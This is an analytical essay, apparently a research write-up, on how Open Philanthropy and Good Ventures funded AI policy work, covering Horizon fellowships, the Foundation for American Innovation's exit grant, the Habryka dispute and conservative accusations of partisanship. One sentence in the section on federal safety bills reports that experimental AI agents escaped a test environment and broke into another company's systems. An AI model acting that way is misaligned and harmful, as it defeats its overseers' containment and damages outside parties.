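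Still, more money may have gone to Republicans through the fellowship than through the think tank grants. The 2022 cohort cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow including training and administration. At that rate, nine Republican placements cost about $1.7 million, compared with the $976,000 that FAI received. The estimate is rough because some fellows stayed for a second year and other donors paid part of the later costs.

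Some Horizon fellows also went to openly conservative think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation, one of the largest. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists FAI and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party among past hosts. Donors to Horizon were therefore supplying staff to conservative organizations, though this would not appear in any grant entry.

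### Whose money it is

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, about 39%. Another 58% came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which don't have to name the donors whose money they pass on. The National Philanthropic Trust also pays some of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy's donors could therefore have supplied anywhere from about 39% to more than 95% of the total.

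Horizon seems to have started as an independent organization entirely on money from funders connected to Open Philanthropy. Grantable lists its 2022 revenue as $11,937,990, exactly the sum of the Good Ventures grant and a $100,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Good Ventures reported its grant a year later, probably because it and Horizon booked the money at different times.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon now had to raise money widely and that it refuses donors who want particular policy outcomes. Its other supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, presumably the charity of Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor who backs Republicans. The size of the fund's gift isn't public. According to the fundraising site fundsforNGOs, Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government money.

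Some people in the field believed a grantee could lose its funding by becoming associated with the right. Horizon's savings probably protect it against such a loss better than its list of donors does. At the end of 2024 it had $20 million in assets and was spending $5.2 million a year, so at that rate it could have continued for almost four years with no new money.

### The Wilson Center's classes for staff

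In January 2022, the month of the first fellowship grant, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger follow-up to the Wilson Center's pilot course on AI. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* lists $2,011,251 over two years for training congressional staff and other policymakers. (Open Philanthropy first gave the amount as $2,023,322.) Added to the $691,214 counted in the table of think tanks, the grant brings the Wilson Center's total to about $2.7 million, nearly three times FAI's.

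A class avoids the most awkward feature of a fellowship, which is that an outsider pays someone in a lawmaker's office. The staffers who attend already have the lawmaker's trust and keep the same boss and salary, so a Republican office can send somebody for a few sessions without taking on a stranger. But a few sessions help an office much less than a full-time expert can, and the office loses what staffers learned when they change jobs.

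The funder's influence, if any, would come through the choice of teachers and topics. When Open Philanthropy funded the earlier Wilson seminars, it called finding and empowering influential experts "a key component" of its AI policy strategy. Nonpartisan training can still give some experts a much larger audience than others. Good Ventures published no attendance figures by party with the 2022 grant, so it is unclear how many of the trainees worked for Republicans.

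### What Politico found

In October 2023, when Congress was starting to write AI bills, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Horizon fellows worked for all three of the main partners on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Rounds and Young. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was proposing licenses for companies that develop advanced AI. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside a Senate AI forum that was closed to the press.

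Politico also found that Open Philanthropy, in an August 2022 document, had invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's site. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen for beliefs about long-term AI risk. That may be true, but a program that advertises for people with a certain interest will attract many of them even without screening.

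Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more worried about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy staff through a foundation that was independent only in name.

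Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the program. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones, though many AI experts disputed this. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy.

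Both men pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as other organizations that pay for congressional fellows. These organizations are fair precedents for the practice, but they are not completely separate from Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

Skaggs's objection seems stronger than Stretton's. Under Stretton's rule, hardly any donor who cared about AI could pay for an AI expert in Congress, which would leave Congress with lobbyists' advice or none. Disclosure has much smaller drawbacks. Horizon's website listed fellows and their hosts, but a staffer from another office would have had to look up Horizon's funders to connect a fellow with Moskovitz.

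Politico did not show that any fellow had changed a bill to suit the funder. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. But Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Levine also said that Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". This is a reasonable answer to the researchers Politico quoted, who feared that talk of extinction would crowd out problems such as bias and misinformation. It doesn't answer the charge of partisanship, because grantees who don't share those concerns could still be mostly Democrats. But partisanship was not the main complaint in 2023. Skaggs, one of the critics, was a Democrat, and another had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill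 of Rights.

### Does a Republican host mean Republican trust?

That changed as soon as conservative media picked up the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation described the program as the work of a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization and added that Moskovitz and Tuna had donated to Democrats. It named the fellows in Rounds's and Young's offices along with those working for Democrats, so having Republican hosts didn't protect the program from the label.

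Two years later the Examiner raised similar suspicions about a Republican bill, Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Examiner pointed out that many effective altruists favor limits on chip exports to China, and asked Banks's office whether its fellow had helped shape the bill. The office did not respond. National security hawks also want export controls, so Banks hardly needed a fellow to suggest them, but hosting one gave the bill's opponents a way to attack it.

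A Republican office that takes a fellow has shown that it wants free expert help, as nearly every office does, but not that it approves of Open Philanthropy. Before Open Philanthropy's program began, TechCongress was getting seven placement offers for each fellow, and AAAS had 100 offices interested in 30 fellows. Even Senator Ted Cruz, whose 2024 letters questioned outside influence on AI policy, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge's assessment for donors.

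A better test is whether offices keep fellows on when they have to pay them. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full time, and two fellows who had worked on export controls, one of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, received offers of further government work. Founders Pledge found that everyone who had completed the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. These outcomes suggest that offices trust the individual fellows, which is Horizon's aim, but a fellow with a good reputation in a Republican office has no particular reason to use that reputation to defend Moskovitz.

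Congressional fellows also can't make a public case to other conservatives the way Pat Nolan did for criminal justice reform, because they work in private on the member's priorities. If Horizon is right that hosts fully control the work, its donors are paying for general competence and can't expect the program to make Republicans more worried about catastrophe. The program is more useful to Open Philanthropy if fellows bring that worry with them, but the ethics objection is then stronger too. Fellows probably have some influence, since an expert who cares about a risk will tend to mention it when asked for advice.

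The bad press does not seem to have made fellows unemployable. Horizon kept adding Republican hosts after 2023, and its 2026 cohort was its largest. Its board may also have included a prominent Republican. Cause IQ, a nonprofit directory, lists Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in both Trump administrations, as a member.

Some Republicans may prefer to choose their own expert. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas began recruiting a fellow to work only on AI, apparently the first such hire by a House member (Irwin, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*, 2026). Committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge in Congress, and the majority party hires most of them. A fellowship that works with both parties can keep some expertise in minority offices, but it can't give them a think tank to call when they want a conservative argument for an AI bill.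 The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) could fill that role. Horizon was still working with FAI in June 2025, almost a year after Open Philanthropy's exit grant to FAI, when the two hosted a reception for people considering careers in AI policy.

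## Why did support for a conservative think tank end in 2024?

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) in June 2023 and its second, an exit grant, in July 2024. FAI was the only openly conservative think tank among the main AI policy grantees. The published entry for the exit grant includes no reason for it, and most of what outsiders know comes from a public argument about Moskovitz's politics later that year.

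### What FAI did, and what the grants paid for

FAI, formerly the Lincoln Network, was not mainly an AI organization. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* describes efforts to modernize and strengthen Congress, along with "The Realignment", a podcast about a new political and economic consensus. An interest in whether government can cope with new technology leads fairly naturally to AI, and at least one FAI writer took the larger risks seriously. In May 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist there, called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, a big government-led research effort. The first grant followed a month later. Talks may already have begun by then, but Hammond probably didn't need a grant to persuade him that AI safety mattered.

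The first grant was $552,500. Open Philanthropy described the second, of $423,500, as "operational support", which usually means salaries, rent and other running costs.

The exit grant was fairly generous. If the first grant covered the thirteen months until the second, FAI was getting $42,500 a month, and the second grant of $423,500 would fund the work at that rate for another ten months, until about May 2025. A serious quarrel is therefore unlikely, because a funder rarely gives ten more months of support to a group it has fallen out with. Open Philanthropy may still have been disappointed with the work, since exit grants are meant to ease the loss of funding whatever the funder's reason for leaving.

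### What else Good Ventures was leaving

Good Ventures dates the exit grant to July 2024, a month after it announced that it was leaving several sub-causes. It published no list of them, so forum users compiled one, naming wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, the possible moral status of digital minds, and gene editing. According to one reply under Good Ventures' announcement, some of the exits were related to AI.

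That November, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024) asked the affected groups to describe their losses. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had lost its main support for work on invertebrates and wild animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its money. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, took over funding for some of this work until the end of 2026.

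None of these fields is conservative, so a wish to stop funding Republicans can't explain the withdrawal as a whole.

But right-of-center AI policy was probably on the unpublished list too. In October 2025, Berger updated the June 2024 announcement to say that Good Ventures would consider more of this work. The same update reopened work on digital minds, which Good Ventures had declined to fund in 2024. Berger would probably not have announced both changes there if the limit on right-of-center work had come from an unrelated decision.

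### Habryka's accusation

The accusation of political bias came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the rationalist website LessWrong. He wrote that in policy work Open Philanthropy avoided "anything that is even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz, who he thought was too active in the Democratic Party to want any association with the right. Habryka called the comment speculation and said he was quite confident only of the broad trend. Another user reposted it in Tremlett's thread on November 6, 2024, the day after the presidential election.

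In a further comment, Habryka narrowed the claim. He accepted that Open Philanthropy funded openly bipartisan groups such as Horizon. He also thought that many of its staff would hate to see AI become a partisan issue and would love to fund more organizations on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints prevented them. In his view, even the bipartisan groups' funding was not fully secure. If a Horizon alumnus became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the fellowship, he thought Horizon's funding would be in danger, but a prominent Democrat could do the same without any risk to it.

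Habryka expected this to make AI policy more partisan, which could happen even if Good Ventures never refused a conservative grant. One donor supplies most of the money, and nobody outside knows exactly what would upset him. Open Philanthropy can't easily explain this without embarrassing him, so grantees have to guess.

Suppose a think tank gets $5 million a year from Good Ventures and is considering a $300,000 project with a conservative partner. If it sees a 10% chance of losing the whole grant over the project, the expected loss is 0.1 × $5 million = $500,000, which is more than the project is worth, so it drops the project. If most grantees reason this way, Republicans hear about AI safety mainly from people with Democratic connections, which gives them some reason to distrust it. The next conservative project then looks even riskier. This could happen even if the grantees were wrong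 about the donor.

The evidence from grantees' behavior is mixed. Horizon kept adding Republican hosts and held a joint event with FAI after the exit, so fear did not stop at least one large grantee from working with Republicans. But lending experts to both parties is about the safest way to do that, and there would be no public record of a bolder project that a nervous grantee abandoned.

Habryka was also an interested party. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong, and by November 2024 Lightcone had lost that funding too. He thought the funder's overall effect on the world was bad. His main sources were unnamed people in and around Open Philanthropy, so readers could not check what he had heard. These are good reasons to discount his account of Moskovitz's motives. But a grantee with money still at stake would have been much less likely to say any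 of it in public.

### The denial and the counterexamples

Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, replied on November 7. He quoted Habryka's sentence about right-of-center policy work and wrote, "This is false." Habryka asked for evidence the next day, and Robinson gave none in the thread. Robinson was right about the literal claim, because a single grant is enough to refute a statement about "anything" that is "even slightly" right of center. But Open Philanthropy could have made one such grant and still been strongly biased against the right.

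Other people did offer examples. Max Nadeau pointed to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported to discuss development aid with conservative lawmakers there. Habryka answered that "right of center" means something different in Norway, and that his complaint was about American politics. Another reply in Tremlett's thread cited the grants to the Niskanen Center and the American Conservative Union. These are better examples, but the most recent dates from 2021 and none was for AI, so they provide little evidence about a change that Habryka dated to 2023 or 2024.

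FAI, an openly conservative think tank, was a better counterexample than any of these, but nobody in the thread mentioned it. Good Ventures had paid it for AI policy work only four months earlier. Habryka could have replied that this was the last payment.

### Was the objection to racism?

The person who replied about Niskanen also proposed a different motive. They thought Open Philanthropy objected to racist views among people drawn to the rationalist community, and had no general objection to conservatives. They gave the example of "human biodiversity", a label for claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. The background was a dispute about speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference.

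In 2025, a commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* argued that people who find something racist often say it will damage the community's reputation, because they want to avoid an endless debate about racism. Others, the commenter wrote, then conclude that these people cared only about reputation. The commenter admitted to knowing very little about the background.

This explanation is plausible for Lightcone, given Moskovitz's remark about paying for a platform for somebody he loathed. It does little to explain why FAI lost its funding, since FAI is not a rationalist organization and nobody in these exchanges accused it of racism. The argument conflated Moskovitz's break with an online community and his attitude to conservative policy work.

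David Mathers, another commenter, drew a more useful distinction. He had no problem with a donor who turns down right-wing projects because he thinks their ideas are bad. He found it "a lot dodgier" if the donor might think the work was fine but refused it to keep his influence among Democrats. FAI's grants were for AI safety, which Moskovitz supports, so disagreement with the funded project seems an unlikely reason for ending them, though he may have disliked FAI's other work.

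### What Open Philanthropy's own staff confirmed

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handled AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, gave the most informative answer. After the election, he wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his team thought work with conservative audiences was especially urgent and regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several funders. A reader asked about the absence of Good Ventures from that passage.

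Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and were far from Habryka's description of "even slightly right of center". Someone asked which kinds he meant but seems to have received no answer.

Muehlhauser's account is much better evidence than Habryka's, because Muehlhauser had good reason to play the restriction down. He did not name FAI, but it is hard to think of a group more likely to have been excluded, since FAI was openly conservative and both of its grants were partly for advocacy.

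Muehlhauser did not think the restriction mattered much in practice. He believed other donors had millions of dollars for such work, maybe tens of millions, and years of searching had turned up only a few projects that were good enough. Habryka doubted this because Muehlhauser had conceded that the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. Habryka also thought the staff had never met most of the people on the right who could do good work.

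FAI doesn't fit Muehlhauser's argument well. If good conservative projects were so scarce, it is surprising that the funder stopped supporting one it had already investigated and funded for a year. Perhaps another donor was ready to take over, or his team no longer thought FAI was good enough. Otherwise, the restriction did lead the funder to drop a good conservative project.

### Asking an AI model to find the conservatives

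Habryka also tried to check his claim against the grant record. On November 8, 2024, he gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January and asked whether any might count as a grant to a right-of-center political think tank or organization in the United States. The model found none.

Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, asked for the same test on the left. The model picked out 11 of 151 grants (about 7%), worth $6.4 million (about 4% of the money). Several of its choices are doubtful. It included two groups that campaign for more housing, a cause with supporters in both parties, and an association of plant-based food companies. It counted the Clinton Health Access Initiative twice, mainly because of its connection to the Clintons. Kaufman disputed some of these classifications, and Habryka agreed that the answer wasn't great.

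The file probably didn't include FAI's July 2024 exit grant. If it had, the model should have found the grant. Habryka ran the check in November, but all eleven grants on the left-of-center list date from January to June. The model's total for the file was also only about $162 million, while Habryka estimated elsewhere that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. So ten months into the year, the file held little more than a quarter of a normal year's money. Many grants had evidently not appeared yet, and FAI's may have been one of them.

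The model may also have missed an entry that was there. Neither the name "Foundation for American Innovation" nor the aim of improving AI safety sounds conservative, and the model seems to have relied a good deal on famous names. Anyone who still has the file could check by searching it for FAI.

Finding the grant would not have settled the argument. It refutes Habryka's claim if every 2024 grant to a conservative think tank counts, but an "exit grant" is also an example of the withdrawal he was complaining about. Habryka warned that the change was less than a year old, so a lack of conservative grantees in the 2024 list was weak evidence.

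### What Moskovitz said about reputation

Habryka gave a fuller account in a podcast, Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton's *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, he said, a project's risk to that reputation had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

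The dates fit FAI well, since its first grant came at the very start of that period and its exit came after the period ended. The shortage of contact fits too. Explaining a $423,500 grant to a skeptical donor takes about as much of his time as explaining a $10 million one, so small, awkward grants are obvious ones to drop.

Moskovitz thought "reputation" was too narrow a word and preferred to talk about non-financial costs, including energy, attention, stress and political influence. In the June 2024 argument, he at first agreed with Habryka's guess that he had strong opinions about anything that could hurt his public image or was "weird" in a costly way. He later took this back because readers had heard only the part about image. Under Good Ventures' announcement, he gave the example of anxiety about "potential retribution from our national political work". He said the cuts had concentrated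 on areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high.

Readers still disagree about how to interpret this. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the reputation explanation an oversimplification. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to some misreadings but confirmed the general account. A later commenter thought Moskovitz also felt morally responsible for grants he had no time to examine.

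An earlier grant on the left had also caused Moskovitz trouble. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group for what he called totally unrelated work, and the group later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney. He said that people in the city largely reviled them for it, though he had not voted for Boudin. His worry about answering for other people's politics therefore went beyond what Democrats would think.

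FAI could have fit his description even if there was no rule against conservatives. A Democratic donor is unlikely to feel much conviction about a conservative think tank, and its other publications might embarrass him in an election year. The exit grant was less than 0.1% of Good Ventures' annual giving, so he had little reason to accept that risk. His fear of retribution is harder to connect to FAI, because any retribution for supporting Democrats would presumably have come from Republicans, and funding a conservative think tank might even have helped with them.

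### Weighing the explanations

FAI was already openly conservative when Open Philanthropy first funded it, so its politics alone can't explain why the support ended. Something must have changed between June 2023 and July 2024.

Support most likely ended because of limits on what the donor would accept. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had a restriction, the exit came a month after the wider withdrawal, and Berger later announced a looser policy under the same post. Concern for reputation would be one of the donor's reasons, so it is not really a rival explanation. Staff who knew Moskovitz and Tuna's views could also have proposed an exit grant themselves, without a formal veto. However, none of this evidence mentions FAI, and Muehlhauser warned that most outside guesses about why his team had declined to fund something were wrong.

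The main alternative explanation is that FAI's work produced poor results. Open Philanthropy published no assessment of that work, so outsiders can't rule this out, but a year is a short time to judge policy advocacy. FAI's later influence under a Republican government doesn't settle the question, because in July 2024 nobody knew who would win the election.

A change in FAI's politics seems a less likely explanation. Nobody in the dispute suggested that FAI had moved closer to Trump during the 2024 campaign, or that it lost the grant for that reason, though a conservative think tank might well have made such a move. Comparing what FAI published before June 2023 with its work from the following spring would be a reasonable test.

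The internal case for the exit grant would probably explain most of why support ended. It might show that the staff wanted an ordinary renewal but knew Good Ventures would not pay for one, which would make the donor's preference the cause, or that they had rated FAI's work below their usual standard, which would make poor results the cause. It would also help to know whether the staff recommended FAI to other donors after July 2024. Muehlhauser said his colleagues had helped some organizations that Good Ventures had stopped funding to find money elsewhere, and they would be unlikely to do that for a group whose work had disappointed them.

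Testing for party bias requires comparing FAI with a similar group that has different politics. The closest is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has a Democratic president and received its grant a month after FAI's support ended. If Open Philanthropy made that grant, a general loss of interest in funding AI advocacy can't explain why it dropped FAI.

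## Why did critics see the funding as Democratic, and were they right?

In July 2024, the month of FAI's exit grant, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas named Moskovitz in letters about outside influence on the Biden administration's AI policy. Over the next two years, Trump's AI adviser, a populist-conservative group and several conservative news outlets made similar accusations. Together, the critics made four claims: that Moskovitz is a Democrat, that people from organizations he funded staffed the Biden administration, that those organizations pushed Democratic policies, and that the grants went to groups on the left. Critics often treated evidence for one claim as proof of another.

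### Moskovitz's own donations

Moskovitz is one of the largest Democratic donors in the country. In September 2016 he pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump and other Republicans (Mount, 2016, *Facebook’s Co-Founder Just Pledged $20 Million to Defeat Donald Trump*). AFP's *Facebook co-founder gives $20mn to Clinton, Democrats* (2016) lists the recipients, which included Hillary Clinton's joint fund with the Democratic Party, the progressive groups MoveOn.org and Color Of Change, and some nonpartisan voter registration efforts. Within six weeks he and Tuna had given another $15 million, according to the news agency JTA.

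| Election | Reported giving | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $35 million | Two gifts, with Tuna |
| 2020 | Over $40 million, perhaps up to $100 million | At least $22 million to one pro-Biden group in six weeks |
| 2024 | $50.7 million | Ninth on a national list of donors |

The 2016 gifts look smaller in election records. InfluenceWatch counts $18.5 million from Moskovitz and $7.9 million from Tuna, for a total of $26.4 million. Gifts to voter registration groups may explain some of the gap, because nonprofits don't always have to report their donors to election officials.

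Moskovitz's 2020 total is the least certain. *Left-Wing Billionaire Dustin Moskovitz*, a profile by the conservative watchdog Capital Research Center, reports that he spent over $40 million supporting Biden. Schleifer (2024), in *DustinBucks*, put Moskovitz's spending against Trump that year at up to $100 million. Much of the money went to Future Forward, which bought late television advertising for Biden. Moskovitz gave the group at least $22 million between the start of September and mid-October, according to Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*.

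*The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (Newser, 2025) uses figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. Only two of the ten, Moskovitz and Michael Bloomberg, counted as "solidly Democratic/liberal". Moskovitz again seems to have given late. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) found a little over $55 million from him in records from 2020 to September 20, 2024, most of it for the 2020 election.

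Some people thought Moskovitz was more opposed to Trump than loyal to the Democrats. Solomon wrote in *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* that Democratic insiders in Northern California expected the money to stop if Trump lost in 2016. Trump was the Republican nominee in all three elections, so the donation totals can't show which motive was stronger. But LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists $3.5 million from Moskovitz to a group that supports Democratic Senate candidates. A Republican who dislikes Trump might be reassured if Moskovitz gave mainly to defeat Trump, but a Trump appointee would probably consider such a donor worse than an ordinary Democrat.

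### Matheny and Buchanan at the White House

The claim about staffing is also true, at least for CSET. Jason Matheny, its founding director, held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. In that period he hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives these details, based on government records the newspaper obtained. When Matheny hired Buchanan, CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy.

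Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the same law that lets Horizon place fellows in agencies. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. So taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time, whereas donors pay for Horizon's fellows. Critics of "the program" tend to treat these two arrangements as one.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Matheny is also an odd example of a Democratic operative, since he had run an intelligence research agency under Trump.

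The more serious accusation was a conflict of interest. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time both men entered government. Buchanan then helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. This is weak evidence that anybody steered Buchanan, who could have favored the limits for the same reasons as any China hawk. The Examiner conceded that donors often choose people who already agree with them. That probably happened here, and it still gives a rich donor more say than other citizens, because he funds people he agrees with in jobs from which governments recruit.

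In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. This was four years after the appointments, too late to address concerns people had at the time.

### What Cruz alleged

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department on July 1, 2024. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced that letter and similar ones to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. He pointed out that Biden's October 2023 order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and that by April the White House was reporting that they had met every deadline so far, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the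 rest of the work, and asked for their names, duties and written agreements by July 15.

His complaint about secrecy was well founded. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had already found in 2022 that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used the law. The auditors also saw advantages in the program, and their criticism was not partisan.

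The passage on Moskovitz is weaker. In the letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz called him a leader of effective altruism who "is paying the salaries of his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz's only source was a New York Post article from that March. Horizon pays the fellows, and it has other donors besides Moskovitz. Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside. That description fits his other example, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, better than it fits Moskovitz, who held shares in Anthropic but did not run an AI company.

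Cruz also opposed Biden's order on policy grounds. He thought it would discourage innovation and protect established companies from new competitors, and evidence that those companies' friends had carried it out would help him discredit it.

In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny, who by then ran RAND, and asked for a detailed account of RAND's part in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). This was probably the critics' best example. Senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to the order, and RAND had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy for AI and biosecurity in 2023, according to the news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. (The earlier table of AI policy grants includes at most $2.5 million of that. If all of it was for AI policy,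 FAI's share of the dollars falls from 0.6% to about 0.5%.)

That November, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had illegally lobbied on AI without registering as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* names the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British organization that Open Philanthropy had also funded. By then Cruz had accused people connected to the same funder of serving big technology companies, Democrats and Europeans. These accusations could all be true, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

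### Which policies had Republican backers?

Biden's executive order on AI is the policy that best supports the claim that grantees pushed a Democratic agenda. It required developers of the most capable models to report on their work to the government, and companies to disclose large computing clusters. Congress had never voted on those requirements, so they had not needed Republican support, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

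Chip export controls, by contrast, divided Republicans. National security hawks such as Senator Banks supported them, while the Trump administration rescinded a Biden rule restricting exports. Among AI companies, Anthropic wanted controls, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that American firms weren't short of advanced chips, according to the Washington Examiner.

State regulation also divides Republicans, although critics often treat opposition to preemption, a federal ban on states' own AI laws, as a sign of left-wing politics. Two attempts to limit state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, accused the effective altruist network of spreading California's AI safety law, SB 53, to Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Trump won all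 five states in 2024. The network may well have lobbied there, but it could only have succeeded by persuading Republicans.

Federal safety bills have had Republican sponsors as well. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, co-wrote the licensing plan that Richard Blumenthal was promoting in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a separate bill on advanced AI the same day. These details come from a hostile article in *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026), which also lists Anthropic as the largest source of contributions to Obernolte's campaign.

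The claim that the funding was Democratic is mostly wrong as a description of the policies. Both parties were divided over whether to regulate AI, and hawks and defenders of states' rights often sided with the safety groups. The claim became easier to believe after January 2025, when the new administration came out against regulation and anyone still arguing for it could look like part of the opposition.

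### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Americans distrusted AI because of a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said its backers were Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, his main evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

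Sacks is a venture capitalist with close ties to Silicon Valley investors and has long argued for leaving AI largely unregulated. He had both a political and a possible financial interest in blaming public distrust on donors.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has spent years cataloguing groups that warn about AI, did the research behind the accusation. She identified hundreds of these groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest. She called the movement top-down rather than grassroots. Weiss-Blatt is a critic of the movement, but her total is plausible, since Open Philanthropy's AI commitments for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million.

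Sacks concluded much more from this research than it can support. Much of the money pays for technical work that the public never sees. The poll compares two countries that differ in censorship, economic growth and much else, so it can't show what effect the donations had. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, also rightly pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers these billionaires talk about. If the money were driving public opinion, people's fears should be closer to the donors'.

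An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view that leaders of both parties shared. The spokesperson said the funder supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks, but didn't mention any conservative grantees. FAI would have been an obvious example, though mentioning it by then would also have led people to ask why the support had stopped.

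### What the 99.8% counts

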